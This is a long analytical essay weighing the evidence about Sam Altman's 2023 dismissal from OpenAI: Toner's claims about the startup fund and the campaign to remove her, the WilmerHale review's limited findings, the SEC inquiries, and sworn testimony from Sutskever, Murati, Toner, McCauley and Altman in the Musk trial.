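### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

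The first claim has held up well. OpenAI and Altman have both explained why he owned the fund, without saying that he had told the directors. In February 2024 the company said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. By April he no longer owned it. His later testimony about taxes is compatible with this explanation. But even a good reason for owning the fund would not have excused him from telling the directors, who found out only because D'Angelo asked.

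The second claim is less well supported. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* reports that a search found no public statement in which Altman said he had no financial interest in OpenAI. He had often said that he had no equity. Toner may have been thinking of things he told the directors in private, but she has not said when he said them or in what words.

Under cross-examination in May 2026, Altman acknowledged an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Tech Brew. If he told the directors he had no financial interest, he was wrong. The claim that he had "no equity" was true only of shares he held directly.

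It is also unclear how much the fund mattered in the decision. Field and Lopatto (2026), in their running notes on the trial, gave Altman's lack of candour about the fund as the primary reason for his removal. Ortutay and O'Brien, however, reported that Toner said in her deposition that there was "no one single cause". Her words are a better guide to what she thought than the notes, which are a reporter's summary made in the courtroom.

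Altman's ownership of the fund mattered even if he never made any money from it, because it could have affected which decisions he was allowed to vote on. Under the rules OpenAI announced in 2019, only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The fund invested in other companies, so owning it may not have disqualified him, but the other directors could not judge that without knowing he owned it.

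### The campaign to remove Toner

Toner said her October 2023 paper had received far too much attention. She said Altman damaged the directors' trust after it came out, when he "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board.

Altman first complained to Toner about her paper. She then emailed the other directors about it and offered to answer questions, according to Bloomberg. The whole board therefore knew about the dispute, and Altman could have argued his case to everyone together, but he spoke to some directors separately.

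Accounts differ on what Altman told other directors. The Journal's sources said that in one conversation he "left a misleading perception" that another director thought Toner should leave. Bloomberg's sources said he attributed specific words to McCauley. The New York Times reported that McCauley, when other directors asked, called the claim that she wanted Toner gone "absolutely false". Toner calls it lying. These accusations differ because Altman could have created a false impression by reading too much into a vague remark of McCauley's, but it is much harder to invent a quotation by accident.

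Evidence at the trial showed that Sutskever was one of the people Altman spoke to. According to Field and Lopatto, Altman told him that another director had suggested Toner resign, but that director said she had never suggested it.

Altman's replies have been general. The day after the podcast appeared, he said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. When Musk's lawyer asked him in 2026 whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so", DW reported. He has not publicly given his own version of the conversations about McCauley.

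Sources disagree about what Sam Altman reportedly offered to apologise for. Bloomberg's sources said he would apologise for misrepresenting directors' views, which would concede the main point. The Journal's sources described an apology for his behaviour toward Toner over her paper, which might concede only that he had treated her badly. The offer is weak evidence either way, because unnamed people described it, he made it while bargaining for his job, and, according to Kanebridge News, he returned to OpenAI without apologising.

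Sutskever said in his deposition that he had found it strange for Toner to publish the paper and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least once he had supported it. Altman could therefore have truthfully told others that Sutskever agreed with him that Toner should go. But what he allegedly said about McCauley, that she wanted Toner out, would still have been false. If Sutskever gave his support after hearing that claim, it may have helped to persuade him.

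The number of votes needed to remove a director explains why the directors took this so seriously. The 2016 bylaws required four of the six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made three, and McCauley would have been the fourth. (The others could also have persuaded Toner to resign without a vote, and a director is more likely to resign if she believes that most of her colleagues want her out.) The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted that November, argued that with Toner gone, Altman would have had a temporary majority, enough to choose her replacement and then fill the other vacancies with people who agreed with him. That majority depended on Brockman and Sutskever continuing to vote with Altman. The prospect of it would have given him a motive, and it explains why the directors did not see the matter as a personal quarrel, but it is not evidence of what he said.

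Toner was the only named witness to the alleged lie when *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* called the evidence equivocal. The evidence is stronger now because McCauley has confirmed under oath that Altman's claim about her contributed to the decision. Both women had fallen out with him, and no document recording the conversations is public. (The Journal wrote that directors "swapped notes", which may mean only that they compared memories.) Still, McCauley knows better than anyone whether she wanted Toner off the board. The allegation is also more specific than Toner's claim that Altman kept denying any financial interest in OpenAI, for which she gave no dates and did not quote him.

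### Taylor and Summers reply

OpenAI's new board answered twice. Taylor sent the podcast a statement saying he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He cited the WilmerHale review and pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

On 30 May Bret Taylor and Larry Summers published a longer reply in The Economist. They did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that both women had given the review ample input, and that it had rejected the idea that any safety concern required Altman's replacement. They also defended the launch of ChatGPT, which Toner had cited, on the same grounds as Altman, that it was a research project built on an existing model.

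The board members defending Altman also said that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found him "highly forthcoming" on all relevant issues and consistently collegial with his managers (Business Insider, *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman*, 2024).

Taylor and Summers had dealt with Altman directly and had been watching for exactly this problem, so their experience is some evidence of his candor. But it covers the period after his return, when he had good reason to be very candid with the new board because he had just lost his job over a charge of not being candid and then regained it. Taylor and Summers also faced the same difficulty as their predecessors, since directors can't easily notice what nobody has told them. D'Angelo served on both boards and could have compared Altman's conduct before and after, but he did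 not sign the reply.

Murati's testimony contradicts the remark about Altman's managers more directly. She was one of those managers until she left OpenAI, and she said her problems with him had continued after his return. She testified that he put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus doubted that the reply was written in good faith. He defended the old directors' motives by pointing out that they ended the crisis by giving up their seats and letting Altman return instead of letting the company dissolve. That is a fair answer to people who thought Toner wanted OpenAI destroyed, but it has no bearing on whether her examples were accurate.

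### When do weak examples add up?

Toner anticipated the objection that her examples were small. She said Altman could offer an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any individual case, and that the four directors stopped believing him only after years of this. If she is right, excusing each example separately does not answer her complaint, which is about the pattern.

Weak pieces of evidence can add up, as they did for the hypothetical outsider whose estimate rose from 20% to 94% after six independent incidents. But that outsider counted only the lapses, and a fair count also has to include the times Altman told the board what it needed to know.

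Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Altman had 300 such occasions over several years, and that a careless but honest chief executive fails on 2% of them and a habitual misleader on 4%. The honest one would average six lapses. If Altman had six in total, the 294 occasions on which he reported properly count in his favour, and the outsider's 20% estimate falls to about 4%. If he had twelve, and the six are just the ones a former director felt able to mention, the estimate instead rises to about 73%.

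So the same six examples can support opposite conclusions, depending on how many others there were. Toner said she could not share all of hers. She and the other directors had at least a rough sense of how often Altman had kept them properly informed, which the public lacks, so the pattern may have been good evidence for them but poor evidence for everyone else.

Outsiders can learn more from the kind of lapses than from the number. Careless people's mistakes sometimes help them and sometimes hurt them, whereas the lapses of someone who is managing a board tend to benefit him. Altman gained little by not mentioning ChatGPT. His silence about the fund spared him questions about his independence. What he allegedly said about McCauley would have helped him remove a critic, so it is much stronger evidence that he was managing the board than the other two.

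OpenAI was growing very fast and its board had few routines, which could innocently explain both the ChatGPT launch and the fund. It doesn't explain why Altman attributed to McCauley something she hadn't said. His defenders need a second explanation for that, such as a misunderstanding, and the more separate explanations they need, the less likely it is that all of them are true.

Toner said the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman when he began his campaign against her in late October. People who are already suspicious may hear an ambiguous remark as another lie, and so see a pattern that isn't there. McCauley's flat denial is less open to this doubt, because she knew what she herself had said without having to interpret anything.

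General complaints about Altman are the weakest evidence. The review speculates that at almost any large company a journalist could find five employees willing to say anonymously that the chief executive was frightening or manipulative. If that is right, such complaints about Altman should hardly change anyone's mind, however many people repeat them. First-hand testimony from a named person is stronger evidence, and the review highlights Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years and wrote that Altman had lied to him on various occasions. Irving was not on the board, so his account is at least partly independent of the directors', but he did not describe the occasions.

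Toner weakened her case by adding claims about Altman's earlier jobs. She said that managers at Loopt, his first company, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". The Journal had reported this from unnamed sources, and the events were more than a decade old. She also said that Y Combinator had fired him. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham replied that it had only told Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. On this account, Altman didn't leave entirely freely, but he wasn't fired either. Graham had already objected to the word "fired" in the Journal five months before Toner used it.

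## What did the WilmerHale review find?

The review that Taylor and Summers cited against Toner was an internal investigation that Altman agreed to, among other conditions, to regain his job, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). The directors had little leverage by then. According to a person familiar with the talks, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), they did not want the company to fail or its staff to leave for Microsoft, but they also did not want to put Altman and Brockman back on the board or appoint new members who might not stand up to the two men. Most of the directors gave up their seats, but Altman and Brockman stayed off the board during the investigation.

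### Who ran the review

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Taylor and Summers later wrote in The Economist that they had chaired the committee. Neither had taken part in the dismissal, but D'Angelo, the board's only other member at the time, had, so the lawyers had to examine his conduct too.

Taylor and Summers were not entirely detached, though. They got their seats through the settlement that reinstated Altman, and a finding that he should be removed would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) notes that Quora and Sierra, Taylor's start-up, both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology.

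WilmerHale finished its review in thirteen weeks. According to OpenAI, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the prior board, executives and the prior board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They considered the management and governance problems that people had raised with the prior board and others they found themselves, and briefed the committee several times.

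The WilmerHale review was much bigger than the first McDonald's investigation. A review on this scale would probably have found an obvious fraud. But outsiders can't tell from the number of documents which questions the committee wanted answered.

### The findings

OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024. The findings themselves take up two paragraphs, and the table covers all of them.

| Finding | What it settles, if correct | What it leaves open |
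|---|---|---|
| A "breakdown in trust" between the prior board and Altman led to the events of 17 November | The directors had stopped trusting him | Whether he had given them good reason |
| The November statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales" | The directors gave their real reasons | Whether they had judged him correctly |
| The directors believed that removing him would ease "internal management challenges", and did not expect to destabilise the company | They were trying to fix a problem and misjudged the reaction | What the challenges were |
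| Worries about safe or secure products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what it told investors, customers and partners did not lead to the decision | Several popular theories were wrong | What Altman had told the board |
| They acted on an "abridged timeframe", without notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry, or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns | The process was hasty and one-sided | Whether a better process would have ended differently |
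| They acted within their "broad discretion" | They were entitled to dismiss him | Whether they were wise to |
| Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | They could have kept him | What the conduct was |

The second finding is the most helpful to the directors. If WilmerHale was right, they dismissed Altman because they believed he had not been candid with them, though they could still have been mistaken. Many people had suspected in November that "not consistently candid" was a cover for a quarrel over speed, money or power.

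That finding is a little hard to reconcile with the finding about process. The directors had publicly cited a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that they had acted "without a full inquiry". Both can be true if the directors discussed Altman for weeks without investigating him properly, which is roughly what Sutskever and Toner later described under oath. WilmerHale may also have meant only that the statement was accurate about the decision and the reasons for it, not about the review that preceded it.

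The list of subjects that WilmerHale ruled out as causes of the dismissal resembles the one in Lightcap's memo to staff the day after it. Lightcap had blamed a breakdown in communication, where WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust. The resemblance makes him look better informed than he seemed at the time. However, the statements on WilmerHale's list are those OpenAI made to investors, customers and business partners, and the directors had complained about what Altman told *them*. The list also doesn't show that Altman described safety reviews to the board accurately, since directors who found that he hadn't might well have called it a loss of trust.

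Speaking to reporters that day, Taylor said the review had concluded that "the board acted in good faith", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. This goes somewhat further than OpenAI's written summary, which doesn't use the phrase "good faith". The phrase means that the directors acted honestly and for a proper purpose. Coming from the man who replaced them, it is good evidence against the theory that they staged a coup for private ends, though they could still have got their facts wrong.

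OODA Loop (2024) reported that Taylor also called the matter "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". This description doesn't show who was at fault, since trust can break down because one person lies or because the other becomes too suspicious. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that the company had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it led to a dismissal.

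### What "did not mandate removal" means

Suppose a court may suspend a driver's licence for speeding but doesn't have to. If a lawyer concludes that a driver's speeding did not mandate a suspension, that means only that the court had a choice, not that the driver kept to the limit.

WilmerHale's finding about Altman has the same form. His conduct might not have mandated removal because he had done nothing wrong. It might also have justified removal without requiring it, because the directors had alternatives, such as giving him a formal warning or telling him in writing what he had to report.

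OpenAI did not explain what kind of conduct would have mandated removal, or whether the standard came from the law, the company's own rules or the lawyers' idea of good governance. If it came from the law, it was easy for Altman to meet, as it was for Eisner at Disney. A law firm applying a similar standard could have concluded that Altman repeatedly withheld information from his directors and that they were still free to keep him.

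The finding about "broad discretion" is also limited, because it means that the directors were allowed to dismiss Altman, not that they were right about him. A board with that discretion may dismiss its chief executive for reasons that turn out to be weak. Together, the two findings mean that the prior board could properly have dismissed him or kept him, which is consistent with almost every serious account of his conduct, from habitual deception to a misunderstanding.

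Several news organisations made the findings sound more favourable to Altman than they were. ABC News, in a story carried by Good Morning America, wrote that his removal "wasn't warranted", which would mean that the directors lacked sufficient reason. Gerut wrote that the review had absolved the board for firing Altman while also finding that it should not have fired him. WilmerHale's reported findings include no such judgment. Bloomberg was more careful, writing in an opening sentence reprinted by The Japan Times (2024) that the inquiry had cleared him of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". But Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), drops the qualification.

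The committee and the board, not WilmerHale, expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman. The committee reviewed the findings and recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire the two men. Directors can reasonably have confidence in a chief executive for many reasons besides his past candour, including that almost the entire staff had threatened to leave without him.

### Did the lawyers think he had been candid?

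In its summary of the review, OpenAI does not say whether Altman was candid with the board. It does not mention the ChatGPT launch, the startup fund, what Altman allegedly said about McCauley, or any other incident. Readers had to infer the answer from the findings OpenAI did publish, and they reached two different conclusions.

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. Some inferred that it had found no lies, but that follows only if lying to a board always mandates removal, which is doubtful. BP's board did treat deliberate deception as serious misconduct, and many people would expect any board to do the same. But whether a lie obliges directors to dismiss someone depends on what it was about, how well they can prove it, and how much losing the person would harm the organisation. Even if WilmerHale found no lies, Altman could still have lacked candour.

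Others concluded that OpenAI had avoided the question. This reading fits the text better. The company was putting Altman back on its board that day and plainly wanted to end the argument. Reporting that WilmerHale had found him candid would have helped him more than listing subjects the dismissal was not about. OpenAI reported no such finding, which suggests that the lawyers had not reached it.

There are more innocent explanations. The lawyers may have heard conflicting accounts of private conversations and found no document that showed which were true. The committee may have asked only whether the directors had acted properly and whether Altman could stay. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid announcing that its former directors had made a false accusation, which could have started another dispute.

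The omission doesn't show that WilmerHale found something terrible, either. The new directors would have taken a large risk by endorsing Altman if their own lawyers had just told them he was a habitual liar, especially during a securities investigation. Most likely, the lawyers either found conduct somewhere between full candour and gross dishonesty or did not rule on the question.

OpenAI's accompanying reforms are a small further clue. The board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, adopted new governance guidelines, and created more committees, including one for the mission. The first two measures match complaints from the time of the dismissal that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the startup fund and that employees feared what would happen if he learned they had spoken to the board. But a fast-growing company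 with a small board would probably have needed such measures anyway.

### What OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI was both WilmerHale's client and the subject of its review. Communications between a client and its lawyers are generally privileged, which means an opponent in a lawsuit cannot demand to see them. OpenAI could therefore choose which conclusions to publish and keep the evidence behind them private.

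*OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to give Musk's lawyers documents about the dismissal, though such orders do not normally cover privileged material. The following February, the lawyers asked the court to keep the WilmerHale findings from the jury. They argued that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope and independence, according to *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (PYMNTS, 2026). They also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent firm instead of weighing the facts themselves. Musk stood to gain if the jury never heard about a review that many people thought had cleared Altman, but his objection is fair, because other readers of the summary also have limited ability to examine the review's scope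 and independence.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed with him. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated 25 March, allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. It barred defence witnesses from saying that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which the company relied, because that would have required a "mini-trial" on the investigation. *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the jury would not hear about the review or Musk's alleged drug use. The judge did not find that WilmerHale had been biased or wrong, but the review was not tested at the trial, which was the best opportunity to do so in public.

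Sources disagree on whether WilmerHale wrote a report. In March 2024, OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI had published only a summary of the findings. Two years later, PYMNTS wrote that the company had not made the report public. But Tech Brew, covering a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, wrote that the inquiry "didn't end up producing a written report".

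OpenAI's wording fits Tech Brew's account better. In the summary, the company refers to WilmerHale's "findings", to briefings, and to "the record developed by WilmerHale", but never to a report. Journalists may have assumed that a three-month investigation ended with one. The exhibits attached to Musk's motion didn't include a report either, only board resolutions, OpenAI's press release, emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. This is weak evidence that none existed, since OpenAI could have withheld a report as privileged. WilmerHale probably delivered its findings orally, but the only direct support for this is Tech Brew's second-hand account, and the judge's order kept the subject out of the trial.

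Companies sometimes prefer an oral report because an opponent could obtain a written one. OpenAI had reason to be careful in March 2024, when it had received a subpoena and Musk had just sued. But without a written report, nobody can now compare what the lawyers concluded with what the company published. Later directors would have to rely on the memories of those who heard the briefings, and one of the committee's two chairs, Summers, resigned from the board in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

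It is also unclear whether the newer directors learned much more than the public did. OpenAI announced the election of three directors on the same day as the findings: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. GZERO Media had written beforehand that WilmerHale would present its findings to the board, but according to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers briefed the committee, which then made a recommendation to the full board. The company does not say whether the three newcomers heard from the lawyers directly, or whether they were among the directors who, in Taylor's words, "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

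### The securities regulator and the prosecutors

The directors' accusation also interested people with the power to demand documents, because if Altman had misled his board, he might have misled investors too. American law forbids companies to mislead investors, even if their shares don't trade on a stock exchange.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*. Officials in New York sought internal records from current and former executives and directors, and examined Altman's internal communications. The Journal revealed the civil investigation at the end of February 2024, shortly after OpenAI had closed a share sale.

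Even earlier, during the November crisis, federal prosecutors from the US attorney's office in Manhattan and other regulators asked OpenAI's executives what the board's statement meant, according to Futurism's *Looking Into It*. The executives were in a poor position to answer because they were asking the directors the same question.

These inquiries were not evidence that Altman had done anything wrong. Some of the Journal's sources called the SEC's investigation a predictable response to the board's statement, and one said the agency had not pointed to any particular statement by Altman as misleading. WilmerHale's findings, published a little over a week later, were useful to OpenAI here because they said the dismissal did not arise from statements to investors. But that finding was about the directors' motives and did not establish that everything OpenAI had told investors was true.

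Neither inquiry is known to have led to charges, a settlement or a formal closure. The SEC often ends investigations without announcing it, so both inquiries probably ended quietly, but that is a guess.

Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported that in May 2026, Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the SEC to vet OpenAI's filings carefully before the company sold shares to the public. They were worried about Altman's personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI, a separate matter from the 2023 subpoena. OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a public offering, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. A public prospectus might show whether the earlier investigation is still open.

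## What did testimony under oath add in 2025 and 2026?

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. A magistrate judge ruled that the events of November 2023 were relevant, so lawyers could question under oath the people who had removed Altman. Musk also runs xAI, an AI company now part of SpaceX, and stood to benefit from holding back a competitor, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) points out.

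OpenAI never published what witnesses told WilmerHale. In the lawsuit, witnesses testified under their own names, and opposing lawyers could ask them how they knew what they claimed.

### The Sutskever memo

Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. Steven Molo questioned him for Musk, and Sarah Eddy questioned him for OpenAI. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected to many of their questions.

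According to the transcript, the independent directors asked Sutskever to write the memo. He had already been telling them about his concerns when they asked whether he had screenshots to support what he was saying. He thought the question most likely came from D'Angelo, or perhaps from all three together, but could not remember when. So by the time he collected the material, he had made up his mind about Altman and the directors had heard his conclusion. That is normal for someone making a complaint, but it means the 52 pages set out one side of a case rather than the findings of an inquiry.

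On the first page Sutskever wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He confirmed to Molo that this was his view at the time and said he had wanted the directors to know about it. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination."

Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he worried that "those memos will somehow leak". When Molo asked what would happen if they did, he called it "a generalized concern". He gave a much more definite reason for not sending it to Altman, which was that Altman would make the discussions disappear. The memo survived, and Musk's lawyers showed it to him as an exhibit.

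Sutskever said "memos" because there were two. The second criticised Brockman, and Sutskever sent it to the board as well. At the end of the deposition, Molo complained that he had only learned that day that Sutskever had a copy, and Agnolucci replied that Musk's side had never asked for it. The directors removed Brockman from the board on the same day as Altman and said even less about that decision, so the second memo might help explain it.

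Eddy also asked about a newspaper report that Sutskever had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman's replacement. Sutskever said the report was correct. He had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman had not been feasible before then, but he said he had been considering it for at least a year.

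This answer helps explain why the board acted in November 2023 and not a year earlier, after the release of ChatGPT. It also shows that Sutskever's distrust did not begin with a quarrel that autumn. But someone who has wanted the chief executive gone for a year is likely to notice evidence against him more readily than evidence in his favour, and to question it less.

### What Sutskever had not checked

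Eddy took Sutskever through the memo section by section and asked where he had got each claim.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
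| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought of a safety review | Murati's screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei, then at OpenAI, against Murati | Murati | Amodei |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati criticised him | Material from Murati, including her written review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Altman would neither accept nor reject conditions set by the researcher Dario Amodei | Not stated, but Sutskever was one of the people affected | Amodei and Brockman |
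| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | Partly his own experience | Pachocki |

Sutskever had not asked Lightcap, Brockman, Kwon or Yoon. When Eddy asked why, he said more than once, "It didn't occur to me." He also said that he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me".

Sutskever said he simply hadn't thought of asking these people. Secrecy would have been a better excuse, since any of them might have told Altman about the questions and Sutskever was anxious to keep him from finding out, but he didn't give that as his reason.

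Of Sutskever's claims, the one about Y Combinator was the furthest removed from what he knew himself. He wrote that Altman had created chaos there, started too many projects and set people against each other. Lightcap had apparently told Murati, who told Sutskever, who told the directors. Sutskever did not explain how Lightcap knew. Toner later made a similar claim, which Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham disputed. She may have relied on press reports, but she had also read the claim in a document by Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, where it would have looked more solid than it was.

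The directors who received the memo share some of the fault, because there is no sign that they contacted the people it named, who might have confirmed or contradicted it. In the memo, Sutskever had suggested that they talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and had named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether the directors had followed his suggestions, and he had not discussed it with them. To his knowledge, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder.

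Eddy asked whether Sutskever had since learned facts that changed his view. He said "No," but that he had learned the importance of "firsthand knowledge". He added that second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but is "an invitation for further investigation". They were discussing the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and he admitted that he had only thought he knew Altman's position on it. That admission was about how he worked. It does not show that the memo's main charge was false, and he did not withdraw the charge.

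Unlike the other rows of the table, the last two describe events in which Sutskever was involved himself. In the first, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever told Eddy that he thought these conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. On that account, Altman avoided an unpleasant decision, which can badly damage a company but isn't lying. The episode was also old by the time of the memo, when Anthropic had already existed for two years.

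The Pachocki episode comes closer to supporting the charge. Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him, but he had to learn from Pachocki or someone else what Altman had told Pachocki. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived the conflicting messages as lying, but Agnolucci objected so strongly that Sutskever never answered. Pachocki was one of the three researchers who resigned in solidarity with Altman on the night of the dismissal, so either he remembered the conversations differently or he didn't think they were a reason to remove Altman.

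Sutskever's finances make the testimony more believable in one respect. Reuters put his stake in OpenAI at about $5 billion in November 2025, the month after the deposition. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because "I don't know who else it would be". He therefore had good reasons to protect the company, and he still confirmed what he had written about its chief executive. (He also runs an AI start-up of his own, Safe Superintelligence, but a rival's small advantage would hardly make up for a fall in the value of that stake.)

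### Murati at the trial

The jury in Oakland, California, watched Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. She said he had at times been deceptive with her and others, had pitted executives against one another and had undermined her as technology chief.

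Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which reprints part of a Business Insider report, has a slightly different wording, in which Altman told the second person "a completely different thing". The difference matters a little, because a manager who tells two people different things may only be stressing what each needs to know, while telling them opposite things means that at least one heard something false or that he changed his mind in between. Her testimony that Altman was sometimes deceptive makes the harsher reading more likely. She gave at least one example, in which she compared what Altman and Kwon had told her and found that their accounts did not match.

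Murati had put some of this in writing long before anyone sued. Field describes a document dated 30 September 2022, two months before the launch of ChatGPT, that listed her complaints and that she apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people led to "chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, because "I don't want to find out from others". She also wrote that she often heard from him that OpenAI was moving too slowly or somebody was failing, but also that he didn't really know what was going on and might be wrong, which seemed to conflict.

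The document's date makes it very unlikely that she invented her complaints later to justify her part in the dismissal or to help her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. But the document is mostly about a boss who changes priorities, goes around his managers and hedges, which fits the word "chaos" better than the word "deceptive".

Murati also said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, which gives her less reason to have exaggerated her complaints about him. But Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", Reuters reported. Perhaps she listened and complained without ever agreeing that he should go, or she favoured his removal until she saw the company starting to collapse. One of them may also remember those conversations in a self-serving way, because her involvement in the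 plan would make Sutskever look less alone but Murati less consistent.

### The directors at the trial

Toner, also on video, gave the fullest summary of the board's reasons. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she said, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. The pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight. The longer version on Slashdot also includes his "manipulation of board processes" and concerns from two members of his inner management team about how he managed.

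Honesty is therefore one of the four items on the list. A chief executive can resist oversight openly, by arguing with directors or ignoring their requests, and can be a bad manager while telling the board everything. The statement of 17 November mentioned only candour. Either the directors thought the lack of candour caused the other problems, or they chose to make public only one of several reasons. Toner's answer is consistent with both explanations, although she listed honesty and candour first.

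The jury heard segments of McCauley's video deposition the next day, 7 May. According to The Mendocino Voice, she seemed nervous and sometimes halting. Her "buckets of concerns" were much the same as Toner's: resistance to oversight, lies, and what senior leaders were telling the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also said the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. As an outside director, she could judge for herself whether Altman was honest with the board, but she depended on employees for what she knew about the company's culture.

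Zilis, who had been a director until earlier in 2023, testified in person. Besides her complaint about ChatGPT, she described her unease over a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion Energy, a nuclear energy start-up in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. The idea "felt super out of left field", she said. But according to Slashdot, the two men had disclosed their investments to the board. This is one of the few times described at the trial when Altman told the directors about a personal interest that might have embarrassed him. It makes it harder to attribute his silence about the startup fund to a settled policy of hiding such interests, though it also shows that he knew directors would want to hear about them. Given her ties to Musk, whose company Neuralink employs her, Zilis had no obvious reason to volunteer a point in Altman's favour.

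Sutskever testified in person on Monday 11 May. Much of what he said repeated the deposition, but he put his conclusion about Altman more broadly, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He also criticised Musk, which makes him harder to dismiss as a partisan of either side. Ortutay and O'Brien reported him saying that Musk's early push for a controlling stake in OpenAI "just felt aggressive to me", and WIRED described him as coming to OpenAI's defence.

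### Altman's answers

Altman took the stand the day after Sutskever. According to DW, Molo read him accusations from other people's testimony, including that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy. Molo then asked whether Altman had misled people in business. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman said. Molo said that was not the question and repeated it, and Altman said he did not think he had.

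These answers are of little use as evidence because almost anyone, honest or not, would describe himself as honest under such questioning. "I do not think so" also leaves open the possibility that people felt misled without his intending it. His answers about particular events, such as his reasons for owning the startup fund, are more useful because readers can check them against documents and other people's accounts.

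Altman's lawyers complained in a legal brief that Molo had presented "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in the cross-examination, Tech Brew reported. They had a point about the method, because a lawyer's question isn't evidence, and repeating an accusation in one gives a jury no new evidence about whether it is true. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Musk's lawyers drew on testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, as well as older criticism from Altman's career. The jury had already heard all three witnesses. But "unsubstantiated" is too strong for accusations that witnesses had made under oath about conversations they took part in.

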